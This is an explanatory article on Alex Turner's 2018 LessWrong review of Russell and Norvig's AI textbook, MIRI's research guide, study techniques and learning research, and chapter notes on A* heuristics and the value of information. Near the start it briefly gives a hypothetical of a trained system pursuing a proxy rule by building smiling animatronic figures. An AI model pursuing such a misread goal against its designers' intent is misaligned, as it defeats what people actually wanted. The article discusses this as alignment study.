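# Alex Turner's 2018 review of "Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach" and textbook self-study for AI alignment

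## The review, the reading list and the textbook

"The Art of the Artificial" reviews *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (AIMA), the standard university textbook on AI, written by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Alex Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, posted the review on the web forum LessWrong in late March 2018. Turner was reading the book to prepare for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The review combines notes on the chapters with an account of how Turner got through them.

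*A Guide to MIRI's Research*, the reading list by Nate Soares that Turner was following, gives an example of how a system can fail to learn what its trainer intended. Someone trains a system on scenes full of happy people, labelled "good", and scenes full of sad people, labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits may be that people like human-shaped things that smile, and the system may then build tiny animatronic figures with happy faces. The training data included no such figures labelled "bad", so nothing in it contradicted the rule.

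Much of the discussion of such problems takes place on LessWrong, where members post essays under usernames (Turner's is TurnTrout) and readers vote and comment. Many alignment researchers publish there or on its sister site, the Alignment Forum, as well as in papers, so an outsider could post study notes where researchers might see them.

### Where Turner started

Turner had begun a doctorate in 2016 and was working on computer-aided molecule generation. Early in 2018, Turner became convinced that somebody had to solve the alignment problem. Turner later said that he remembered little formal mathematics or computer science at that point, so he studied many textbooks to catch up.

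The posts show roughly how rusty Turner was. Turner finished the first book, Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory*, in just over a week alongside a heavy course load, and spent three hours on the proof of Zorn's lemma (if every chain in a partially ordered set has an upper bound, the set has a maximal element). Turner had no mathematics degree and no teacher for this material, and worried about finishing the list only to discover at a research workshop that the standard had been too low. By the time of AIMA, Turner was mostly familiar with decision theory and comfortable with deep learning in outline. But chapter 7 was Turner's first formal encounter with propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", which is surprising for someone two years into a computing doctorate.

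### The MIRI research guide

The list came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. According to the EA Forum wiki, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013.

In 2013, before joining MIRI, Soares worked through Louie Helm's course list for would-be MIRI mathematicians and reviewed the books on LessWrong under the username So8res. *Book Review: Naïve Set Theory* (So8res, 2013) summarizes the contents of Halmos's 1960 book, then complains that it feels dated, uses inconsistent notation, and presents axioms as facts when a modern mathematician would treat them as tools. The review then addresses practical questions, such as whether to learn set theory at all and whether to learn it from this book, and suggests that MIRI find something more modern.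 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, commented that the reviews were "badass". A little over a year later, Soares was a MIRI researcher, credited the course list with starting that path, and had written its replacement.

Turner knew these reviews, and the post on Halmos mentions Soares's warning that skipping one word can set a reader back hours a few chapters later. Other people had already reviewed the book thoroughly, so Turner deliberately departed from the model and shared "insights" instead of summarising the chapters. The later reviews kept the word "insights" in their titles, and Turner's posts don't work as digests of the books.

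MIRI announced the new guide as a replacement for Helm's list and promised regular updates. Soares wrote it for students who wanted to become MIRI researchers and for professionals moving from other fields. The reading is mostly mathematics because MIRI's researchers believed that nobody knew, even in principle, how to build a reliably beneficial system with unlimited computing power.

Soares illustrates this with several puzzles. In one, a deterministic program describes a universe, a second deterministic program describes an agent running inside it, and the task is to say which of the agent's possible actions is best. Comparing the actions requires knowing what would have happened if the agent's program had produced a different output, which has no clear meaning because the program will only ever produce one. In another, a reasoner has the complete design of a Rube Goldberg machine but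 lacks the time to work out which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because it assumes that reasoners already know every consequence of what they know. Better code does not settle questions like these, and MIRI approached them with logic and proof, in work that looked "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering".

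The guide therefore begins with set theory, computability and logic, probability, statistics, machine learning and AI. Six research topics follow, each with its own papers. They include decision theory and corrigibility, the study of systems that cooperate when their makers try to correct them or shut them down. Linear algebra and topology come near the end, among the tools that Soares thought helpful but not required. Soares included the entry on AI, where AIMA belongs, so that readers would know the field and could put MIRI's theoretical work in context. He did not offer AIMA as a course in alignment, so it would be unfair to judge the book, or Turner's use of it, by that standard.

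Soares also advised against treating the list as a syllabus, and in the guide he asked readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away." He recommended that they make sure they know the basics, pick one research topic and study it in depth, skip what they already know, and drop any textbook they dislike.

Most of the promised updates never came. In March 2019, a year after Turner's review, MIRI put a notice at the top of the page saying it had made only light changes since 2015. These were a few swaps and additions, including Larry Wasserman's *All of Statistics*, which Turner also reviewed. MIRI directed programmers to its workshops and engineering jobs, and readers curious about the theory to "Embedded Agency", a newer introduction. In a second notice, from June 2022, MIRI said it was hiring less and not currently running workshops, and recommended other starting points, including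 an *Alignment Research Field Guide*. The page is still online and its mathematics is still valid, but its description of how to join MIRI is out of date.

MIRI has changed more than the guide has. MIRI (2025) says it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022. MIRI (2024) said it changed direction because its staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier AI development. It now has a communications team (about seven people in late 2025) and a governance team that has drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. It still supports "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

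Turner's reading list now prepares people for a kind of job that MIRI has mostly stopped offering. The openings MIRI described in 2025 were for communications and policy work, and recent posts on its updates page include a policy memo on China and the launch of a channel for AI news. A lack of money does not explain this. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

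### The textbook and its editions

AIMA first appeared in 1995, and by 2023 more than 1,500 universities were using it. Turner read the third edition, of 2010. In its preface Russell and Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence*, name the intelligent agent as the theme that holds the book together. An agent receives percepts from its environment and performs actions, and its design amounts to a function from the sequence of percepts so far to the next action. A rational agent does the right thing given what it knows. When outcomes are uncertain, that means choosing the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

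EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*)

Here *e* is the evidence the agent has, *s* ranges over the possible outcomes, P gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes the action, and U is a number measuring how good the outcome is. For a robot vacuum cleaner, *e* would be its sensor readings and U might measure how clean the floor is.

The rest of the book covers the parts of that formula, or ways of managing without some of them. Chapters 3 to 6 cover search, and chapters 7 to 12 cover logic, planning and knowledge representation. Chapters 13 to 17 deal with probability and utility, 18 to 21 with learning, and 22 to 25 with language, vision and robotics. The last two chapters discuss philosophy and the future. This arrangement suited someone hoping to work at MIRI, because Soares calls the theory behind utility functions the most expressive framework available for describing powerful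 agents in his guide, and uses it in every research topic there.

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has 27 chapters. Russell and Norvig allow about a week of lectures for each, so the whole book makes a two-semester undergraduate course. It is meant for students who have studied algorithms and data structures and know some first-year calculus and linear algebra. Turner put the length at 1,052 pages, while a bookseller's entry for *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) gives 1,152. The extra 100 pages are presumably the appendices, bibliography and index. Turner covered the first 60 per cent over a few weeks and most of the rest in two days.

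The current edition of AIMA is rather different from the one Turner read. The fourth edition came out in April 2020, and Pearson's entry for Russell and Norvig (2024), *Artificial Intelligence*, is still for that edition; there is no sign of a fifth. Much of the revision brings the book up to date. According to the preface, it has more machine learning and less hand-crafted knowledge. It also adds chapters that Turner's copy lacked, including one on deep learning and one on deep learning for language. The language chapter has a section on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

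The change most relevant to alignment is that the fourth edition no longer assumes the machine knows the objective. Earlier editions assumed that human designers supply the objective and the machine then maximises it. Russell and Norvig now allow for a machine that is unsure what the people it works for really want. Russell argues elsewhere that the older model becomes untenable as AI moves into real-world use, because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. He also argues that machines uncertain about the true objective would be more controllable and more deferential.

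The machine's deference comes from its uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine proposes the action first and the user vetoes it in the bad case, that case is worth 0 and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6. A machine that was certain of the +10 would gain nothing by asking. The calculation assumes that users know what they want and that asking has no drawbacks, and both assumptions will often be false in practice.

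In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig give the idea a section called "Unknown Preferences" in the chapter on simple decisions, and they cover how to learn objectives from observed behaviour in the chapter on reinforcement learning. A LessWrong post, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, points out that the third edition mentioned existential risk, but mostly by reporting what various scholars had said about it. In the fourth, Russell and Norvig raise the alignment problem themselves, in the introduction. A newcomer following Turner's example with the current edition would therefore meet the subject in chapter 1, whereas Turner had to relate the book to alignment himself.

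### The sequence and the form of the post

The review is the third post in *Becoming Stronger*, a LessWrong "sequence" (a series of posts) that Turner, writing as TurnTrout, subtitled "My journey through the MIRI research guide". It is the second book review in the sequence, because the two earlier posts are the one on Halmos and "Lightness and Unease", a short piece that is not about a textbook. The next post covers Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*.

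The sequence grew to 22 posts, 15 of them on books, and moved away from its subtitle. Terence Tao's two volumes on analysis, a reinforcement learning textbook and an introduction to differential equations all fall outside the guide's headings, and the most recent entry is on *The Manga Guide to Physiology*. By 2022 Turner was looking back on a doctorate that had also turned to alignment. The AIMA review received much less attention than the 2021 post "Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching", with 31 points on LessWrong compared with 376.

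The review opens as a study diary, describing the plan for the sprint and how it turned out. It then goes through the book in order, giving each chapter a sentence that begins "In which the authors", in the style of an old novel. Nine of the 27 chapters get nothing more. For the others, Turner adds whatever he had found confusing, funny or wrong, such as a few lines of quotation or a worked example with the algebra set out. He then gives tips for other readers, including a list of chapters whose exercises they can skip and his opinion that AIMA belongs early in the MIRI list.

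Turner ends with a self-assessment. Turner thought the reading was already helping with classes and the molecule research, but still found machine learning theory confusing in places and proofs "inordinately difficult". Turner resolved to make proofs a strength by the end of the linear algebra book.

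## How Turner studied the book, and what Turner later changed

Turner studied for an hour or two a day during the weeks spent on the first 60 per cent of AIMA. When the winter term ended, more than 400 pages, dozens of exercises and half of the review remained. Turner planned to study for more than 30 hours over the three free days before research work resumed. Finishing took 24 hours over two days, and Turner reports enjoying every moment.

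During the sprint, Turner seems to have progressed faster mainly by studying more hours a day, with only a small increase in reading speed. Turner read about 420 pages in 24 hours of study, or 17 to 18 pages an hour. The earlier 630 pages, at an hour and a half a day for four weeks, come to 15 an hour, though the comparison is rough because Turner gave only ranges for the early weeks. Turner slept from 9:30 p.m. to 6 a.m. as usual, so twelve hours of study a day left about three and a half for everything else.

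All the figures that Turner gives for this studying, in 2018 and later, are one person's estimates, and none comes from a controlled comparison.

### Planning for the sprint to fail

Turner thought the plan was preposterous and would probably end in burnout after three chapters. The response was Murphyjitsu, a planning method from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. LessWrong's *Murphyjitsu* page gives it in four steps, taken from *Hammertime Day 10*, which a user called alkjash had posted about six weeks before Turner's review:

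1. Make a plan.
2. Imagine that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed.
3. If that would come as a shock, stop.
4. If not, work out the likeliest cause, guard against it, and go back to step 2.

Turner came up with four likely causes. To counter burnout, Turner exercised briefly outdoors every hour, listened to the *Rocky* soundtrack, and imagined being the hero of a story, growing steadily more capable while racing against time. Turner also adopted some convenient beliefs, discussed below.

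Turner planned separately for mental exhaustion, in which the mind absorbs ideas less well after seven hours of study than at the start. To guard against it, Turner slept regularly, took breaks for music and dancing, and bought favourite healthy foods in advance. Turner avoided activities that would be hard to stop, and spent some breaks imagining what it would be like to have mastered the rest of the book and comparing that with giving up.

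To keep the exercises from taking too long, Turner changed when to do them. Turner also wanted to do other things, so he set aside an hour or two for the dojo or friends and kept phoning family each night.

Turner called the method invaluable because the predicted problems came up and the precautions dealt with them. This was only one success, and we can't know how the two days would have gone with the same food, sleep and exercise but no formal planning. CFAR's handbook chapter, *Murphyjitsu*, cites some academic support for parts of the technique, such as imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it, but no formal research on the technique as a whole.

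### Exercises and notes

Turner timed the exercise work and found that most of the time went to rereading material that had not sunk in. Doing the relevant questions right after each section cut the time by about 40 per cent, and Turner thought it also improved retention.

Turner picked about seven exercises per chapter at random, skipping programming problems and any that looked trivial or irrelevant. The exercises exposed at least one false sense of understanding. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice in a game search, seemed so easy that Turner neglected to follow the algorithm in a practice problem. Checking answers was harder without a teacher. The only reputable answer key Turner could find was on Chegg, a paid homework site, and its answers were often poor, so Turner recommends StackExchange instead.

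Turner says readers can skip the exercises for chapters 1, 11, 12, 19 and 22 to 27. Someone who skipped them would do about 120 exercises across 17 chapters. Seven of these ten chapters are in the last third of the book, so much of the sprint covered material that Turner thought needed little practice. A reader probably won't keep up the same pace through the chapters on search or probability.

Turner also recommends writing notes on each chapter immediately after reading it. Turner didn't do this for the first half of the book, and later had to skim some 500 pages to remember which parts had been confusing. One commenter pointed out that the skimming had probably helped Turner remember the material, which is plausible given the research on spacing described below.

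Experiments on where to put practice questions give less support to Turner's claim about retention. Uner and Roediger (2018), in *The Effect of Question Placement on Learning from Textbook Chapters*, gave students a 40-page biology chapter. Some questions appeared after the relevant section, some after the whole chapter, and some at both points. On a test two days later, questions asked once helped about equally in either position, and questions asked twice helped most.

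*On the placement of practice questions during study* (2016) covers a laboratory experiment, an online experiment and a classroom study, with 301 participants in all. In each, students did better on practice questions placed throughout the material than on questions saved for the end. This advantage had disappeared by the final test, one to three weeks later.

Testing between sections may still have a small lasting benefit. Don, Boustani and colleagues (2024), in *A Grain of Truth in the Grain Size Effect*, suspected that earlier studies had too few participants to detect one. They pooled 19 comparisons and found that it raised final scores by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. (The other effect sizes in this section use the same unit.) However, their own five experiments used word lists and word pairs, while the studies that found no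 lasting benefit had mostly used texts and lectures, which are closer to AIMA.

Turner may well have saved the time, but his impression that he retained more is weaker evidence, because questions are easier just after the relevant section and that ease can feel like learning. Learners often misjudge which methods work. In *Is spacing really the “friend of induction”?*, participants recognised 75 per cent of the items they had studied at intervals and 66 per cent of those they had studied back to back, yet 71 per cent thought back-to-back study had taught them more. A reader who wants to improve on Turner's rule could answer questions after each section and try some of them again days later.

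### Beliefs adopted on purpose

To guard against burnout, Turner adopted the beliefs "My ego does not deplete", "I am 100% certain that I will succeed" and "Given enough time, I can understand anything". Turner called them "dark-arts beliefs", LessWrong slang for beliefs that people adopt because they are useful, regardless of the evidence. They are hard to reconcile with Murphyjitsu, which depends on an honest estimate of how likely failure is. Turner seems to have made the pessimistic forecast first and adopted the belief in certain success afterwards.

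The psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In 2010, Job, Dweck and Walton reported that in a study of 60 people, only those who believed willpower was limited showed the effect. If so, believing "My ego does not deplete" would help prevent depletion.

Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, repeated the study with 187 people. Participants first crossed out letters in a text, and half of them had to override a habit they had just formed. Everyone then named the ink colour of words such as "green" printed in red. The harder letter task did not significantly worsen performance on the colour task, and beliefs about willpower made no significant difference. The sample was large enough to reliably detect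 only effects of about 0.41 or more, so the study could have missed a smaller one.

Much larger projects have found little or no depletion. A 2016 replication with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories found an effect size of 0.04. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021) reported an effect size of 0.06 among 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Its data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.3. When the researchers included the participants their plan had excluded, the estimate rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. Beliefs about willpower did not change the result.

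Some psychologists dispute these tests. In a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) objected that the 2016 letter task left out the stage in which people form a habit and then have to override it. Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that the 36-laboratory project did not settle the matter either.

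Turner's belief was therefore roughly right about short laboratory tasks, but there is little reason to think holding it helped. It may not hold for twelve hours of study in a day. Carruth's sessions lasted under an hour, and an exploratory analysis in the 36-laboratory project found more depletion among people who reported more fatigue. Breaks and sleep probably helped Turner more than the belief did.

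Turner advised against using such beliefs liberally, because correcting one's real beliefs is already hard. Another LessWrong member adopted a much heavier belief, that the world would certainly end without their efforts, and later reported burnout and emotional trauma. The risk is small over two days with a textbook, but it grows if someone studies this way for years.

### What Turner changed in 2021

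Turner's 2021 post, *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, reconsiders the series of textbooks Turner began studying in 2018. Turner guessed that following the post's advice might have doubled the benefit of that work. The main problem was retention, as Turner estimated having forgotten about 95 per cent of the content.

Turner kept the general skills, such as writing proofs and reading mathematics fairly quickly, and also kept real analysis, which came up regularly in research. Most definitions and theorems faded. After four months away from a graph theory textbook, Turner barely remembered the third of it that he had read. In early 2020 an interviewer asked Turner to integrate *x* log *x*, which takes one use of integration by parts:

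∫ *x* log *x* d*x* = ½*x*² log *x* − ∫ ½*x*² · (1/*x*) d*x* = ½*x*² log *x* − ¼*x*² + C

Turner had revised calculus the previous spring but could not do it, and failed the interview.

A reader who had also forgotten the formula found the answer another way. Differentiating *x*² log *x* gives 2*x* log *x* + *x*, which is twice the target plus an extra *x*. Halving *x*² log *x* and subtracting ¼*x*² to cancel the extra term gives the integral. The reader agreed with Turner about memory in general, but thought this problem called for a better understanding of integration.

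For a long time, Turner blamed his loss of interest in textbooks on a wrist injury that took two years to heal and on the depression that followed. In late 2020, he decided that the real causes were forgetting and diminishing returns on the general skills. Both explanations rest on introspection, and by his own account the first was wrong.

Turner's remedy was Anki, flashcard software that shows a card again after a longer gap each time the user remembers it. Turner had used it at college to learn to read 2,136 Japanese characters in 90 days. In 2018, the year of the AIMA sprint, Turner was spending about ten minutes a day on nearly ten thousand French cards. But a failed attempt to memorise dozens of lines of code for a sorting algorithm had put Turner off using Anki for technical subjects, so Turner never made cards for AIMA.

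After 71 days of using Anki for mathematics, Turner had about 900 cards and reported reviewing them for about 30 minutes a day. Anki's chart showed an average of 12 minutes on the days he studied, but the load was rising and the app doesn't count all the time spent. Turner recommends making cards only from ideas one already understands, adding examples small enough to work out in one's head, and rewriting any card missed more than four times in the first week.

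The other advice also differs from how Turner read AIMA. In 2018 Turner went through all 27 chapters. By 2021 he thought that finishing a textbook was usually a big waste of time, because important ideas will turn up again elsewhere, and that most of the benefit comes from 20 to 40 per cent of the concepts and exercises. Turner admitted that he had wanted to finish textbooks partly because it would look good on a résumé. A reader objected that people tend to skip the hardest exercises, and that the ones they manage may not be the ones that matter. Turner suggests developing a taste for what to choose or asking an expert, but a beginner working alone may have trouble doing either.

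Turner now also reads several books at once, so that he has time to absorb an idea before the next chapter builds on it. Reading the last 400 pages of one book in two days leaves almost no time for that.

Turner's last change was to start with easier books and accept approximate explanations. Turner had given up on a high school chemistry book in its second chapter because its account of electrons was only approximate. Someone who studies fluid mechanics without the necessary mathematics has to learn the equations, the physics and the connection with real water all at once. Starting with a simple book on why logs float lets them learn the connection with real water first. This change matters less for AIMA, which is itself an introduction, than for some of the harder mathematics Turner read afterwards.

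### Spacing and recall in mathematics

Anki combines spacing (returning to material after a gap) with retrieval practice (recalling it from memory instead of rereading it). The evidence is better for spacing than for retrieval practice. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, pooled 31 classroom results covering more than 3,000 students in various subjects. Students learned more from spaced practice than from the same practice done in one block, with an effect size of 0.54.

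Mawson and Kang also stress that spreading study over more days counts as spacing only if learners meet the same material again. By that standard, Turner's slow reading of the first 60 per cent of AIMA was not spaced practice either, because it covered new pages each day. The skimming that Turner regretted came closest. A planned second look at each chapter would have been an easy improvement, even without flashcards.

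The benefit of spacing looks smaller in mathematics. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found an average effect of 0.28 across 27 studies that compared spaced with massed practice. The effect was 0.43 when students learned a procedure in isolation and 0.24 when they learned within a course, but the difference was not statistically significant. The isolated studies tested students at most six weeks after practice, whereas Turner wanted to remember things for years.

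*How the Amount and Spacing of Retrieval Practice Affect … Retention of Mathematics Knowledge* (Lyle, Bego and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to Turner's situation, tracking what students remembered of precalculus. More practice and wider spacing both helped within the semester, but only wider spacing helped students remember into the next one. That fits Turner's experience of doing dozens of exercises and forgetting the content a few months later.

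Spacing does not always work. Ebersbach and Barzagar Nazari (2020), in *No Robust Effect of Distributed Practice on the Short- and Long-Term Retention*, taught 235 university students to solve permutation problems. The students practised in one block, or with a gap of one or eleven days, and took a test one or five weeks later. The gap made no difference. Ebersbach and Barzagar Nazari suspect that spacing helps less with procedures than with facts. But Murray (2026), in a doctoral thesis, found no evidence that the complexity of a procedure changes the effect of spacing.

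Murray and colleagues had only seven studies comparing retrieval practice with restudying in mathematics. The average effect was 0.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.44, so there may be no benefit. Reviews across other subjects put the benefit at 0.5 or 0.6. In *Testing frequency and student achievement*, Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues (2026) also found signs that practice tests help less when the material is complex, though they treat this as exploratory.

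Murray and colleagues had also hoped to compare spaced with massed retrieval in mathematics, the comparison that matters most for Turner's advice, but they found too few studies. Spaced flashcards are a reasonable bet for definitions and theorem statements, though the case for using them in mathematics relies partly on research in other subjects.

There is less evidence for Turner's habit of reading several books at once. Murray and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that mixing types of mathematics problem works better than practising one type at a time, with an effect size of 0.34. Some of that benefit comes from learning to tell the types apart, and reading about physics and statistics in the same week does not train that skill.

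### Readers who got less from Anki

In the comments on *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, one reader endorsed four of Turner's five pieces of advice but rejected spaced repetition, which Turner considered the most important. This reader had tried several times to make it a habit, each time working out why the last attempt had failed and trying to correct for that, but it never worked. Another reader had studied alone full time for about a year and spent months reviewing 100 to 200 flashcards a day, fairly consistently. Much of that material did not stick, while some things the reader had never put on cards stuck very well, and the reader concluded that deep understanding was worth more.

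Other readers had trouble with the cards themselves. One turned nearly every sentence into a card, found the reviews felt like work, and gave up. Another was surprised at how much Turner put on each card, and remembered dreading much smaller ones. Turner later came to agree, and recommended short cards with a few words hidden. But a reader who used Anki for mathematics, algorithms and programming at work said it made technical details easy to recall and sped up projects.

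Some of this disagreement may arise because people put different things on their cards. Turner advises making cards only from ideas one already understands, so a reader first has to learn the ideas from the book and its exercises. This advice doesn't help someone who can't keep up a daily habit. Turner had also made well over ten thousand cards before trying them for mathematics, and a newcomer would lack that practice.

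A year later Turner reported using Anki on 362 of the past 365 days, for an average of 19 minutes a day, and called it "very worth it". That comes to about 114 hours, nearly five times as long as the AIMA sprint. The true total is probably higher, as Turner suspected. A reader who timed reviews separately found that Anki always undercounted, probably because it stops timing when the user turns the card over. Turner gave no figure for retention.

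## What Turner took from the book

Some of Turner's chapter notes make small points. One is that in logic, "if *p* then *q*" counts as true whenever *p* is false. "If I live in Far Far Away, then P=NP" is therefore true for anyone who lives elsewhere, even though whether P=NP is an open question in computer science. Turner thought readers should get used to this early. The notes on search and on the value of information go further and include a proof and a worked calculation. Turner also used the book to argue about how researchers should approach AI and what goals a capable machine would have.

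### Heuristics

Chapter 3 covers A∗ ("A star"), an algorithm for finding the cheapest path to a goal. It gives each state *n* that it reaches a score:

f(*n*) = g(*n*) + h(*n*)

Here g(*n*) is the cost of the path so far, and h(*n*), the heuristic, estimates the remaining cost. A∗ repeatedly expands the state with the lowest score, which means looking at every state one step further on. On a road map, g would be the distance driven so far, and h could be the straight-line distance to the destination.

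The true minimum cost of reaching the goal from *n* is t(*n*), and the cost of a step from *n* to *m* is c(*n*, *m*).

- A heuristic is admissible if h(*n*) ≤ t(*n*) for every state, so that it never overestimates.
- A heuristic is consistent if h(*n*) ≤ c(*n*, *m*) + h(*m*) for every step. If the next town is 30 km away by road, the estimate from here can be at most 30 km more than the estimate from there.

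Cafiero (2026), in *Admissibility and consistency*, explains why these properties matter. With an admissible heuristic, A∗ always finds an optimal path. If the heuristic overestimates, A∗ may put off exploring the optimal path and return a worse one. With a consistent heuristic, A∗ also never needs to expand a state twice, because it has already found an optimal path to each state when it first expands it.

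Turner claimed that all consistent heuristics are admissible. This requires the heuristic h to be zero at the goal. Cafiero makes that part of the definition of consistency, while Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a separate property called "goal-aware". Without this condition, a heuristic that returns 5 everywhere would count as consistent, since 5 ≤ c + 5 for a step of any cost c, but it overestimates at the goal, where the remaining cost is zero.

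The proof is by induction on *k*, the number of steps in an optimal path to the goal. When *k* = 0, the state is the goal, and h and t are both zero.

Now suppose that h never overestimates at states with a cheapest path of *k* steps. Take a state *n* with a cheapest path of *k* + 1 steps, and let *m* be the next state along it. The rest of that path must be a cheapest path from *m*, because any cheaper one would also give a cheaper path from *n*. Therefore t(*n*) = c(*n*, *m*) + t(*m*), and

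h(*n*) ≤ c(*n*, *m*) + h(*m*) ≤ c(*n*, *m*) + t(*m*) = t(*n*)

The first inequality follows from consistency, and the second follows from the assumption about *k*-step states. If a state has no path to the goal, its true cost is infinite, so h cannot overestimate it.

An admissible heuristic need not be consistent. Suppose a path runs from A to B to the goal, each step costs 1, and the heuristic gives h(A) = 2, h(B) = 0 and h(goal) = 0. The true costs are 2, 1 and 0, so the heuristic is admissible. But it is not consistent, because consistency requires h(A) ≤ 1 + h(B), and here h(A) is 2 and 1 + h(B) is 1. Turner's own counterexample was a heuristic that returns a pseudo-random number between zero and the true distance.

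Adding a starting point S shows the problem this causes. S has one road to A, costing 1, and another to B, costing 2.5. A∗ scores A at 1 + 2 = 3 and B at 2.5 + 0 = 2.5, so it expands B first and finds a route to the goal costing 3.5. It then expands A and finds a route to B costing only 2. It has to expand B again to find the cheapest path to the goal, which costs 3. A version that never expanded B again would return the route costing 3.5.

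### Problem relaxation

One way to get an admissible heuristic is to drop some of the problem's rules and calculate the exact distance to the goal in the easier problem. In the 8-puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid, moving one at a time into the empty square. If the player could move any tile directly to its correct square, the puzzle would take one move per misplaced tile. The number of misplaced tiles therefore never overestimates the moves needed in the real puzzle, because each slide can put at most one tile in its correct square.

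Dropping fewer rules usually gives a closer estimate. If tiles must still move one square at a time but can pass over each other, the estimate is the total number of squares the tiles have to travel. This is also admissible, and it is never lower than the count of misplaced tiles. Straight-line distance on a map works the same way, because it is the exact distance for a traveller who can ignore the roads.

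Turner thought relaxation was also "a great way of approaching problems" in general, and the review gives three examples that ignored the limits of real computers. Claude Shannon described a perfect chess algorithm in 1950, Ray Solomonoff formalised ideal induction, and Marcus Hutter formalised a perfectly rational general agent, AIXI, in 2000. Turner added in a footnote that AIXI would have problems even with unlimited computing power, because Hutter's formulation does not treat the agent as part of the world it acts on.

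In a 2020 post, Turner developed this into a research tactic. He was thinking of newcomers to alignment who look for a solution that meets every constraint at once, think of nothing new, and decide they are not suited to the work. He advised them to take the simplest version of the problem that still confuses them, add simplifying assumptions while keeping part of the difficulty, and solve that first. Turner said all his favourite research ideas had come from doing this, though he tended to do it too late.

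Relaxing a problem is less safe in research than in search. The shortest solution to a relaxed puzzle is guaranteed to be no longer than the shortest solution to the real one, but the solution to a relaxed research problem may depend entirely on the assumption that made it easy. This later happened to Turner with theorems about agents that maximise reward, after he decided that trained systems need not aim at reward. One reader of the 2020 post described the skill as alternating between asking whether an assumption would solve the problem and asking whether one can make that assumption. Turner concentrates on the first question in the post, though he also warns against assuming away all the difficulty and against relaxing problems that nobody has posed clearly, such as free will.

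### The value of perfect information

Chapter 16, on simple decisions, states that free information can never have a negative expected value. This seemed wrong to Turner, who imagined being certain of winning a million-dollar lottery and then learning that the ticket would lose. It seemed that the news must lower Turner's expected value, whatever Turner did next.

The definition resolves this. Let *e* be the evidence someone already has, let X be the unknown fact, and let *x* range over its possible values. The value of perfect information (VPI) is

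VPI(X) = Σ P(*x* | *e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*, *x*) − max EU(*a* | *e*)

where each "max" picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility. The first term is what the person expects to get by learning X and then choosing. The second is what they expect from choosing now. Both use the probabilities the person holds before hearing the answer.

Suppose a ticket costs $1, the prize is $1,000,000, the chance of winning is 1 per cent, and utility equals money. Buying a ticket is worth

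0.01 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $9,999

and not buying is worth nothing, so the person should buy. Now suppose a reliable oracle offers to say beforehand whether the ticket will win. The person would buy only a winning ticket, so the expected value of asking first is

0.01 × $999,999 + 0.99 × $0 = $9,999.99

The answer is worth 99 cents. It has a 99 per cent chance of lowering the person's expected profit from $9,999 to zero and a 1 per cent chance of raising it to $999,999. The average is slightly higher than $9,999, because the person saves a dollar whenever the ticket would have lost.

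The same reasoning works for any decision. Someone who receives an answer can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, which on average leaves them as well off as they would have been without it. If some answer would lead them to a better choice, they do better on average.

In Turner's example, a person who is certain of winning assigns zero probability to having a losing ticket. They think the oracle is worth nothing, since it can only confirm what they already believe. If it announces a loss, the news lowers their expectation by correcting a mistake, but hearing it before paying still saves them a dollar.

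In this example, the oracle's answer is worth most when the decision whether to buy the ticket is close. If the ticket costs $10,000, buying and not buying are equally good, and the answer is worth 0.01 × $990,000 = $9,900. If it costs $500,000, the person would not normally buy it, and the answer is worth $5,000.

The result assumes that the information is free and that acquiring it changes nothing else. A card player who peeks at an opponent's hand may do worse if the opponent notices and plays differently.

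### Fundamentals and quick fixes

Turner also drew a lesson about research priorities from Chapter 5, which describes two improvements to game-playing programs. Quiescence search looks further ahead in unstable positions, such as when a queen is about to be captured. When the program reaches its depth limit, singular extension tries moves that have proved strong elsewhere. Turner agreed that both helped but thought researchers should not spend much time on fixes that "don't scale in the limit". He saw the same problem in deep learning, where researchers used many engineering tricks to gain a little accuracy. He wanted more people to study the fundamentals and invent new approaches.

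He was harsher about knowledge that people write out by hand. Chapter 12 covers ontologies, organised lists of the kinds of things that exist and how they relate. Turner found it absurd to think a team could write one general enough to produce robustly intelligent behaviour. Half of chapter 23, by his count, was about forcing English into fixed rules of grammar and meaning, whether people wrote those rules or a program learned them.

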